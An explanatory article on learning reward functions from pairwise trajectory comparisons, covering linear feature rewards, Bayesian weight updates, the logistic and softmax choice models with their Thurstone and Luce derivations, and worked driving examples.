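# Learning reward functions from pairwise trajectory comparisons with linear features and a softmax response model

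## What is learned when a person compares two trajectories?

Preference-based reward learning is a method for teaching a robot or other automated agent how to behave by asking a person which of two behaviours is better. The person might watch two clips of a car in traffic and pick the better one. An algorithm uses a series of these choices to estimate a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a score, and the agent then searches for behaviour with a high score. The method comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

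A widely used model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable properties of the behaviour, and that the person picks the higher-scoring trajectory with a probability that rises smoothly as the gap between the two scores grows. Neither assumption is obviously true of people, and the weighted sum is used mostly for practical reasons. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, call the weighted sum highly restrictive but observe that most methods that select which comparisons to present rely on it and typically need it to scale.

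### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory (ξ) is a finite sequence of states and actions. For a car, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the action might be the steering and acceleration, and ten seconds of driving would be one trajectory.

A trajectory contains too much raw data to score directly, so a designer first chooses trajectory features, φ(ξ), which are a fixed list of numbers that a program can compute from any trajectory. Typical features are average speed and the smallest distance to another car. The running example has two features, speed and closeness to another car, both on a scale without units. Closeness increases as the gap between the cars shrinks.

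The weights w determine how much each feature counts. The reward of a trajectory is R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ), the sum of its features after each is multiplied by its weight. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses this setup. The algorithm can compute the features, so it only has to learn the weights.

Suppose the person in the example has weights (0.6, −0.8) for speed and closeness. She likes speed, but a unit of closeness lowers her reward by more than a unit of speed raises it. With these weights, two trajectories compare as follows.

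| | Speed | Closeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.1 |
| Trajectory B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.3 |
| A minus B | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

In trajectory A, the car drives fast and follows another car closely. In trajectory B, it drives slowly on an open road. Under the person's reward weights, B scores 0.2 higher than A.

A query is such a pair and the question of which trajectory is better. The bottom row of the table contains everything the model uses about the query. Its first two entries form the feature difference, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) = (1, 1), and the reward difference is w·ψ = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A pair with features (2.5, 3.0) and (1.5, 2.0) has the same feature difference, so the model makes the same prediction for it, even though the driving would look different.

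Now suppose she answers "B". If people never made mistakes, we would learn only that her two weights add up to less than zero. We would not learn that the gap is 0.2, that B is worth 0.3, or which feature decided her choice. A person with weights (0.1, −0.9) would have given the same answer. Bıyık and colleagues state that each comparison provides at most one bit of information. People do make mistakes, so in practice the answer provides less. Under the plainest form of the model's logistic choice curve, she picks B only about 55 per cent of the time.

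Each answer is weak, noisy evidence about which of the two trajectories has the higher reward. The algorithm combines many answers to estimate the reward weights, which it can then use to score trajectories that nobody has compared.

### Why ask for comparisons?

A person can also teach a robot by demonstrating the task. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations and looks for a reward under which they would be close to the best possible behaviour. This is a problem when the person cannot give a good demonstration. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives two such cases, moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Someone who steers seven joints through a hand controller will probably produce a clumsy motion, and the recording does not show which parts of it were intended.

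People's demonstrations can differ from what they want, even when the controls are familiar. Bıyık and colleagues cite research on autonomous driving in which people generally preferred a car that drove more timidly than they did.

A person can choose between trajectories A and B without the numerical scale she would need to score them. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, say that people cannot reliably assign a value to a robot's action. There is no natural scale for deciding whether a trajectory is worth 0.1, 3, or 70, and a person may use whatever scale she settles on differently an hour later.

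An engineer could instead write the reward by hand, but a simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. The driving example has the same problem. A reward for speed alone produces a car that tailgates. If the engineer adds a penalty for closeness, somebody must decide how much speed one unit of closeness is worth. The weights contain that exchange rate. With comparisons, the person's choices determine the rate, though an engineer still has to pick the features.

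Most of this is plausible argument, but there is a little measurement too. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot called Ant, answers from people worked markedly better than synthetic answers computed from the task's hand-written reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. This result comes from a single training run with human answers, so it is suggestive at best.

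### The loop

The method alternates between asking and updating.

1. The algorithm holds a belief about the weights, which is a probability distribution over every value of w that remains possible. Biyik and colleagues limit w to a length of at most 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every true preference unchanged.
2. It shows the person a pair of trajectories. A random pair will do, but the literature puts much of its effort into finding pairs whose answers will narrow the belief quickly.
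3. It records the answer, A or B. Some versions also accept "equally good" or "cannot compare".
4. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule. For each candidate w, it multiplies the current probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, and it then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The outcome is the posterior, which serves as the belief for the next query.
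5. When the belief is narrow enough, or the person has had enough, a planner searches for behaviour with the highest reward under the learned weights. A common choice is to use the average of the belief as the estimate.

A small example shows how slowly the belief about the weights can change. Suppose it contains only two candidates, the true weights (0.6, −0.8) and the alternative (0.8, −0.6), each with probability one half. Under the alternative, the reward difference is +0.2, so a person with those weights would lean towards A. The answer "B" has probability 0.55 under the true weights and 0.45 under the alternative, so it moves the belief only from 50–50 to 55–45 in favour of the true weights. The choice of pairs matters because a pair whose reward difference varied more between the two candidates would have shifted the belief more.

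The weights become useful in the fifth step, where they can score trajectories the person never saw or had to imagine. For example, a third trajectory with speed 1.0 and closeness 0.2 has a reward of 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44 under the true weights, higher than that of either A or B. This step is also risky, because a planner will exploit an error in the estimated weights as readily as it exploits their correct part.

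### Where the method came from

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) already used much of this loop, and tested it on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. Swarm robotics motivated the work, because good simulators of a swarm are hard to build and an expert can hardly demonstrate what one small robot among many should do, but she can still tell better behaviour from worse. The robot performs a policy (a rule that maps each state to an action), the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the algorithm fits a score to the rankings, and the robot uses that score to find its next candidate policy.

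Akrour and colleagues already scored trajectories with a weighted sum of features, though no designer chose the features. A clustering program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings, and each feature was the share of time the robot spent in one group. The researchers looked for small weights that scored each preferred policy above its rival by a fixed margin, with a penalty for every shortfall. They had no response model to assign probabilities to the expert's answers. In the maze, the robot reached its goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings without learning a score from them.

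In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) then studied how to choose the next trajectory to show the expert. They considered all the weights that agreed with the answers so far and picked the candidate that gave the highest expected reward if the expert kept the better of it and the current best. They tested this on two standard problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 comparisons, the method performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with a full expert trajectory.

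Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), added a probabilistic model of the responses. They also used shorter clips, because they thought people would find them easier to judge. Both clips in a pair began from the same state, and in three of the four test problems they lasted only 10 to 20 time steps. The model assumed that errors became more likely as the two clips became harder to tell apart, along a curve taken from the normal distribution. Its posterior was over policies rather than reward weights, and it treated the better clip as the one closer to what an unknown target policy would have done. On the hill-climbing car problem, more than 500 random queries were needed to match 50 selected by their method, but selecting queries hardly helped on two of the other problems.

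In all these experiments the "expert" was a program. In the maze, for instance, it selected whichever policy came closer to the goal or got there sooner. The results are good evidence that an algorithm can recover a preference generated by a fixed rule, but they are no evidence about people.

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues combined a linear reward with a noisy response model and a probability distribution over the weights. Their algorithm also synthesised its queries, meaning that it computed two new trajectories that the car could physically drive instead of picking a pair from a stored list. In simulated driving, their method converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not synthesise them. They then ran a study with real users. A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh noted that the person has to wait while the algorithm solves an optimisation problem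 for every question. To shorten the wait, they generated questions in batches, ten at a time in their experiments, though this takes more questions overall.

Christiano and colleagues submitted their paper on 12 June 2017, a month before Sadigh and colleagues presented theirs at a conference, so the two are best read as parallel work. Christiano's group removed the need for hand-picked features by replacing the weighted sum with a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds up the results. They kept the logistic choice model but added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 answers per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward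 function was available, from another 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. The Atari games took 5,500 answers each, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

Bıyık and colleagues write that neural network reward functions typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. That looks too high for the 2017 experiments, which used hundreds or a few thousand. Even 700 is a lot to ask of one person standing next to a robot arm, though, and the linear form is still used largely because it needs fewer comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues used it in 2024 for simulated driving and other robot tasks. They also cite work that used the same response model to recover rewards from the answers of a vision-language model, a system that processes images and text,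 instead of a person's.

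## How is a reward written as a weighted sum of trajectory features?

In the driving example, each trajectory came with two ready-made numbers, one for speed and one for closeness. Reinforcement learning more often starts from single steps. The agent is in a state s, takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a), and the reward of a trajectory is the total. The two descriptions agree if the reward for a step is already a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, which describes a software library for preference-based learning, need one line for the derivation:

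R(ξ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) = w·Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) = w·φ(ξ)

The weights are the same at every step, so we can factor them out of the sum over time. Each trajectory feature is the total of one per-step feature over the trajectory.

For example, trajectory A can be split into two five-second halves. If the first half contributes 0.7 to speed and 0.2 to closeness, and the second contributes 0.8 to each, then weights of (0.6, −0.8) give the halves rewards of 0.26 and −0.16. These add up to 0.1, the same reward as applying the weights to the feature totals (1.5, 1.0).

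Many reinforcement learning problems discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) puts the discount into the features, so that φ(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the step features may also depend on the next state. If the second half of trajectory A counts 0.9 times as much as the first, its features become (1.42, 0.92) and its reward rises to 0.116, because most of the tailgating comes late. The reward is still linear in the features, but the designer now has to assume that the person watching the clip discounts in the same way without being told to.

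Trajectory features can also be averages over time instead of totals. If every clip lasts ten seconds, an average is the total divided by a constant, so using averages changes only the scale of the weights. The choice matters more when clips differ in length, because with totals, a trajectory that earns a positive reward per second gets a higher reward the longer it lasts.

### Features of the whole trajectory

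The person compares whole trajectories, so a feature does not have to be a sum over steps. It can be, for example, the smallest distance to another car, the final angle of a spacecraft or the greatest height of a ball. *APReL* lets designers define φ(ξ) directly and treat different moments of a trajectory differently.

The smallest gap to the next car depends on the whole trajectory, which complicates training for some algorithms. If the gap is 30 metres in the first half and 5 in the second, the feature's value is 5, and the first half adds nothing that an algorithm could reward at the time. A planner that scores complete candidate trajectories can use this feature directly. A learning algorithm that needs a reward at every step has to add the feature's reward at the end, or include the smallest gap so far in the state.

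Summing each feature over the steps avoids the problem only when the reward is a weighted sum of those totals. For comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a neural network on feature totals. The network could rank trajectories but could not serve as a reward for single steps because, unlike a weighted sum, a nonlinear function of a total does not split into one contribution per step.

Bıyık and Sadigh used the following features in three of their simulated tasks.

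| Task | Trajectory features |
|---|---|
| Driving | Distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle, distance to the other vehicles |
| Lunar lander | Final heading angle, final distance to the landing pad, total rotation, path length, final vertical speed, flight duration |
| Ball tossing | Maximum horizontal range, maximum altitude, total rotation, final distance to the closest basket |

The lander features include both totals (rotation, path length, duration) and end states. The ball-tossing task had two baskets, and some of the ten people in the study preferred the red one while others preferred the green one. A ball that lands in either basket gets the same score for distance to the closest basket, so only the other features, such as range, can capture a preference between the two. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that they designed the features by hand and name learning them as future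 work.

### What linearity restricts

The reward is linear in the features, but each feature can be any nonlinear function the designer chooses. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) scores a car's speed v as −(v − 1)², which peaks at a speed of 1. Slowing from 1 to 0.5 lowers this feature by 0.25, and slowing from 0.5 to 0 lowers it by another 0.75. The collision feature is −exp[−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)], where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise distances between the two cars. For cars in the same lane, widening the gap from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the feature by 0.42, but widening it from 1.0 to 1.5 adds only 0.05. Widening it further adds almost nothing, which roughly matches how a driver would judge the extra room.

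For a given list of features, a linear reward fixes the trade-off between any two of them. In the running example, it takes 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, extra units of speed to offset one unit of closeness. This ratio is the same at any speed and in any traffic.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a reward for pandemic policy as one of their test cases. At every step, it subtracts 10 times the share of the population in critical condition, 0.1 times the severity of the restrictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.02 for each level by which the restrictions change. An increase of one percentage point in critical cases therefore lowers the reward as much as one step under the strictest lockdown, or five one-level changes of policy. The reduction is the same whether the share rises from 0 to 1 per cent or from 10 to 11, although a health minister whose hospitals are full might consider the second increase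 much worse. The severity score, however, is nonlinear and rises with the restriction level raised to the power 1.5.

For a given list of features, some sets of preferences cannot be reproduced by any weights. Suppose another driver also prefers B to A, and there are two more trajectories. In C the car moves at speed 1.0 with closeness 1.0, and in D it stands still on an empty road, with both features at zero. She prefers C to D because she wants to get somewhere. But C minus D is (1, 1), the same feature difference as A minus B, so with only speed and closeness, any weights that favour C over D also favour A over B. She dislikes being close while going fast, which a third feature, speed times closeness, can express. Weights of (0.6, −0.1, −0.4) on speed, closeness and their product reproduce both of her choices.

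| | Speed | Closeness | Speed × closeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rate of exchange between speed and closeness now varies. A unit of closeness costs 0.3 at speed 0.5 and 0.7 at speed 1.5.

The table computes this feature by multiplying two trajectory-level numbers, so a car that drives fast in the first half and close in the second gets a high product without ever doing both at once. Multiplying at every step and then adding up the results avoids this and keeps the step-by-step form. Adding all squares and pairwise products to four features also raises the number of weights from 4 to 14, which takes more questions to learn because each answer still provides at most one bit.

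### Why features are normalised

The units of each feature are arbitrary. Multiplying the speed feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves every reward unchanged. The choice of units still affects learning, because the algorithm starts with a prior distribution over the weights, and the same prior implies different rewards in different units.

Suppose that every direction of w is initially equally likely. If the feature difference between A and B is (1, 1), the sign of the speed weight alone correctly predicts the choice for three quarters of the directions. If a change of units makes the speed difference ten times larger, the feature difference becomes (10, 1) and the share rises to 97 per cent. Closeness would then almost never decide a choice under the starting belief, simply because the units changed, and some of the person's answers would be needed to correct this. The size of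 the features also affects how close the predicted choice probabilities are to 0 or 1, since they depend on the reward difference.

Katz and colleagues normalise their hand-coded features so that each feature's average over a trajectory is at most 1 in magnitude. They also orient all four features so that higher values are better and allow only non-negative weights, which leaves fewer candidates to search. One can also divide each feature by its standard deviation over a pool of examples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated users who judge text. The features' raw scales differed by a factor of five, and without scaling, some pairs of users passed a check for distinctness even though their rewards pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine of about 0.95).

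A normalised weight is easier to read as importance, but only relative to the pool of clips. If the clips in one pool vary twice as much in speed as those in another, the same person's speed weight is twice as large.

Units also affect the alignment metric, which researchers often use to measure success, so a published score means little without knowing how the features were scaled. The metric is the cosine of the angle between the true and the estimated weights, where 1 means the same direction. For true weights (0.6, −0.8) and an estimate of (0.8, −0.6), it is 0.96. Multiplying the speed feature by 10 and adjusting the weights to match raises it to 0.998, although the estimate still gets the choice between A and B wrong.

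### Learning a feature from the same answers

Hand-picked features may be too coarse to distinguish one person's preferences from another's. Bıyık and Sadigh used four features to estimate driving weights for ten people after 150 queries, and found that the weights were very similar across people. These people may have similar driving preferences, or the four features may not capture how their preferences differ.

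Katz and colleagues followed up the second possibility by adding a fifth feature computed by a small neural network. The network takes the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car, passes them through one layer of 100 units and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The reward is still a weighted sum, now of four hand-coded features and one learned feature. The researchers adjusted the network and the weights together until the reward differences predicted the person's answers as well as possible.

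Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries that the algorithm selected for them and 75 standard test queries. Of the 100 selected queries, 70 were used to train the network and 30 to choose the best five of 40 training runs. The learned feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2 and 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

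The learned fifth feature also made the best trajectories vary more between drivers. With only the hand-coded features, they were almost identical for everyone except one driver, who had chosen many trajectories in which the car went backwards. The variation alone is weak evidence of personal style, because a network with about 600 parameters and only 70 answers to fit them could easily produce such differences from chance patterns in the sample. The better accuracy on new queries is stronger evidence that some of the variation is real. But for the one driver whose accuracy did not improve, the resulting trajectory was no longer safe, so a learned feature can damage a reward that was working.

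Someone still has to choose the network's inputs. The network received only the distance to the other car, so it could not distinguish being ahead from being behind. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, one driver's feature showed a preference for being in front, but the input did not help for every driver.

### Replacing the weighted sum

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) keeps a short list of features but replaces the weighted sum with R(ξ) = f(φ(ξ)), where f can be almost any smooth function. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, instead of a belief about w. The Gaussian process assumes that trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The similarity of two feature lists falls off as exp(−θ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²),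 where θ sets how quickly. The method fixes f at zero for one arbitrary reference point, since comparisons depend only on differences in reward. It also models choices with a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve.

In one experiment, a robot arm played a kind of mini-golf in which it could vary only two features, the speed and the angle of its shot. There were eight targets, and each of ten people privately gave them different scores from 2 to 9. A weighted sum of speed and angle can favour hard shots over soft ones and left over right, but it can't favour intermediate speeds or angles. Its best shot therefore always lies near a corner of the robot's range, away from most of the targets a person might care about.

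Each method got 15 comparisons per person. The Gaussian process then correctly predicted 74 per cent of new answers, and the weighted sum 62 per cent. People rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9, giving the Gaussian process an average of 6.9 and the weighted sum 3.4. With random instead of selected comparisons, the Gaussian process had an accuracy of 62 per cent and an average rating of 5.1. The accuracy figures are based on only five test queries per person, but the large gap in ratings is stronger evidence for the Gaussian process.

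The task favors the Gaussian process because the researchers chose a reward that is not linear in the two features. A designer who knew where the targets were could use the distance to each as a feature and go back to a weighted sum. The simulations in the same paper are a fairer comparison. When the true reward was linear, the weighted sum learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process did better, and the weighted sum's results depended heavily on how well a linear function fit the reward.

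The Gaussian process becomes slow with many features. It also generalises less, because its estimate returns to the reference value of zero far from the compared trajectories. The person therefore has to compare trajectories from across the space. A weighted sum applies the same trade-offs between features to trajectories unlike any the person has seen, rightly or wrongly. Some researchers fit more than one form of reward. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), for example, evaluates its features with both a weighted sum and a neural network.

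### Generating the features and imagining the trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a language model to choose the features. One copy plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and the two discuss a description of the task and the available measurements. They list what people might care about, drop whatever the measurements cannot capture, then write each remaining feature as a short program. They also guess the lowest and highest total an episode is likely to produce for each feature.

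Because the model's prediction depends only on the features, the queries in the second stage don't need real trajectories. The algorithm draws feature totals at random from the guessed ranges, and the respondent chooses the better of two such imagined trajectories, for instance few critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under looser rules. The two differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. Some of the combinations could never occur, but the answers about them still constrain the weights. The resulting weighted sum can reward single steps in the real task.

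The researchers tested the method in simulators for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic. They ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by a reference reward, and measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. In one version, a language model answered the queries after reading a description like one a careful person might write. The correlation for this version was 0.85 on the first insulin reward and 0.89 on the second. When a language model wrote the whole reward directly from the same description, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.79. The direct method did better on one of the two traffic rewards.

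The generated features accounted for much of the method's performance. In a separate test, where a program answered 2,000 queries according to the reference reward, replacing the generated features with the raw measurements lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.44 on the first insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the second. These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the researchers fitted the program's answers to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they used for the test. No person answered a query in any of the experiments, so the paper does not show whether people can understand trajectories that consist only of feature totals.

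### Linear reward heads in language models

Reward models used to train language models have the same form, with a prompt x and a response y in place of the trajectory. Such a reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by a reward head, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the rest of the network. There are 4,096 of these numbers in the model that Eldagla and colleagues use. If engineers freeze the rest of the network, the numbers are fixed features φ(x, y), and fitting the head to people's choices is the same problem as in the driving example, but with more features.

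Recent work uses a weighted sum to give each person u their own reward, r_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y), with features that everyone shares. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) calls this reward factorization. The paper criticises earlier versions for estimating each person's weights as a single point with no measure of uncertainty, which is a weakness when a person has given few answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) also assumes known features and a linear reward, and extends the choice from two options to any number.

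In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn the shared features from many raters at once. For a new rater, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. They tested this on simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After 10 answers from a new rater, the method predicted about 70 per cent of that rater's other choices. By contrast, refitting the last layer of a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters brought no improvement, apparently because its features did not capture what the raters disagreed about. However, the simulated raters had linear preferences by construction, and a second experiment used other reward models as raters instead of people.

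Eldagla and colleagues looked for the same benefit in real people's answers and did not find it. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. On two datasets, removing the personal deviation did not reliably change accuracy on new pairs. For new people, personal weights fitted to between 5 and 50 answers never did better than the shared weights, and did slightly worse with 5 answers. The method recovered strong personal preferences that they had planted in the data, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that are not linear in these features.

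Learned features also make the weights harder to interpret. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the features and a compensating one to the weights leaves every reward unchanged, so a single weight can't be interpreted on its own the way −0.8 for closeness can. A learned feature can also pick up anything that separates the chosen option from the rejected one. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, a 2025 personalisation method, stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as programming-language lists, with brackets and quotation marks. With the formatting corrected, LoRe's accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent.

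## Why is the choice modelled with a logistic curve?

To update its belief about the weights, the algorithm needs a response model, which specifies how likely each answer is for any given weights. The usual one is

P(A over B) = σ(β w·ψ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here w·ψ is the reward difference between A and B, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The rationality coefficient β sets how steep the curve is.

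This is the two-option case of softmax response, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(βR(A)) leaves 1 on the top and 1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]) on the bottom. The resulting fraction is the logistic function of β w·ψ. The same algebra appears in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models for language models, where the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model.

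In the running example, B's reward is 0.2 higher than A's, so w·ψ = −0.2.

| β | β w·ψ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 20 | −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 to 1 |

At β = 0 she would answer at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing B. The log-odds of A equal β w·ψ, so adding a given amount to A's reward multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, however far apart the two trajectories' rewards already were. At β = 5, each extra 0.1 of reward multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

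The value of β depends on the units of the reward, so it is not on its own a measure of how careful the person is. Doubling β has the same effect on the answers as doubling every weight, so the two cannot be told apart from the answers. Many papers, including *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. If the researcher also limits w to a length of 1, the reward difference between A and B can be at most 1.41, so at β = 1 the model cannot give either answer to this query a probability above about 80 per cent.

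### Adding noise to each reward

Many S-shaped curves can turn a reward difference into a probability. One argument for the logistic curve starts with the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes on a person varies around a most common value. Someone who compares two handwriting samples is comparing two momentary impressions, so the sample that usually seems worse sometimes seems better.

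Thurstone assumed the fluctuations were normally distributed. The logistic curve results if they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise is below x is exp(−exp(−βx)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so a larger β means less noise. In the five-step derivation that follows, d is the reward difference w·ψ.

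1. The person's momentary impression of A is R(A) + ε_A, and her impression of B is R(B) + ε_B. The two noise terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution.
2. She picks A if its total is larger, which happens when ε_B is less than ε_A + d.
3. If ε_A has the value x, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−β(x + d))).
4. We average over all values of x, weighting each by its probability density, β exp(−βx) exp(−exp(−βx)). The substitution t = exp(−βx) turns the average into the integral of exp(−t[1 + exp(−βd)]) over t from 0 to infinity.
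5. That integral is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), which is σ(βd).

With β = 5, the noise on each trajectory has a standard deviation of about 0.26, a little more than B's lead of 0.2. She picks A in the 27 per cent of comparisons where A's noise exceeds B's by more than 0.2. With β = 20, the standard deviation falls to 0.06, and she rarely picks A.

The argument extends to any number of options because the largest of several such totals also has a Gumbel distribution. We can therefore treat all the alternatives to A as a single alternative and repeat the calculation, which gives the general softmax formula (University of Chicago lecture notes, 2023).

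This account assumes that a person has a stable reward for each trajectory, that new noise is added to it each time she compares trajectories, and that she always picks the one with the larger total. It also assumes that the noise has the same spread for every trajectory. That is hard to believe, since a car merging into dense traffic is surely harder to judge than a car alone on a straight road.

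The assumption of independent noise matters less than it may seem. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood will overrate both samples, and an equal shift in both cancels out of the comparison. He also described the opposite case, in which one sample looks worse because the other looks so good. This contrast makes the difference between the two impressions vary more, which would appear in the logistic model as a change in β.

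Nothing in psychology singles out the Gumbel distribution, and pairwise answers could not confirm it, because only the distribution of the difference between the two noise terms affects a choice between two trajectories. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, as Germán Rodríguez notes, but so does the difference between some other pairs of random variables. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes the scores as Gumbel in its main text, but its proof assumes a logistic difference from the start. Identifying the noise distribution requires choices among three or more options.

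The derivation also does not specify where the noise comes from. Psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce treated choice as inherently probabilistic, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). The economist Daniel McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the noise to represent what the analyst does not know about the options and the people choosing.

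Both readings give the same formula, but they imply different behaviour if the driver sees A and B a second time. She might change her answer if her impressions fluctuate, but she will repeat it if the "noise" is really her dislike of a slight weave in trajectory A that neither feature measures. Part of McFadden's noise was also variation in taste among people in a population, which cannot explain errors when one person answers every question.

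### Odds that do not depend on the other options

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax formula without mentioning noise. He required that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on which other options are available, a condition now known as Luce's choice axiom. The formula follows in four steps, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen.

1. Take the largest set of options, and let v(X) be the probability that the person chooses X from it.
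2. By the axiom, the odds of A over B are v(A)/v(B) in every smaller set that contains both.
3. The probabilities in each set must add up to 1, so the probability of A is v(A) divided by the sum of v over that set.
4. Each v(X) is a positive number, so we can write it as exp(βR(X)). This gives the softmax formula.

Adding a third trajectory, with speed 1.0, closeness 0.2 and reward 0.44, illustrates the axiom. At β = 5, the person chooses A, B and the new trajectory with probabilities 0.109, 0.296 and 0.595. The addition more than halves the probabilities of A and B, but the odds of A over B are still 0.37, as they were with only two options.

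The last of the four steps only changes the notation. Luce's axiom implies that each option has a positive number attached to it, and R is the logarithm of that number. The linear reward, which makes R a weighted sum of speed and closeness, is a separate assumption.

The axiom compares a choice from a small set with a choice from a larger one, so it rules nothing out if the person sees only pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) explain in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the classical derivation for two-way choices relies on another condition, Luce's product rule. This rule also requires the person to be consistent, in that her odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. At β = 5, the odds of A over B are 0.37 and the odds of B over the new trajectory are 0.50, so the odds of A over the new trajectory must be about 0.18. If we pick one trajectory as a reference and let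 v(X) be the odds of X over it, the ratio form follows for every pair.

Luce's derivation describes a regularity in behaviour without specifying the mental process behind it, so it is compatible with many theories of the mind. The standard objection, which the Academy traces to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960, is that the regularity can fail when options closely resemble each other. Suppose we show the person A, B and an exact copy of A. The softmax formula at β = 5 lowers the probability of B from 0.73 to 0.58, because the copy receives its own share. A person who cannot tell A from its copy would more plausibly go on choosing B 73 per cent of the time.

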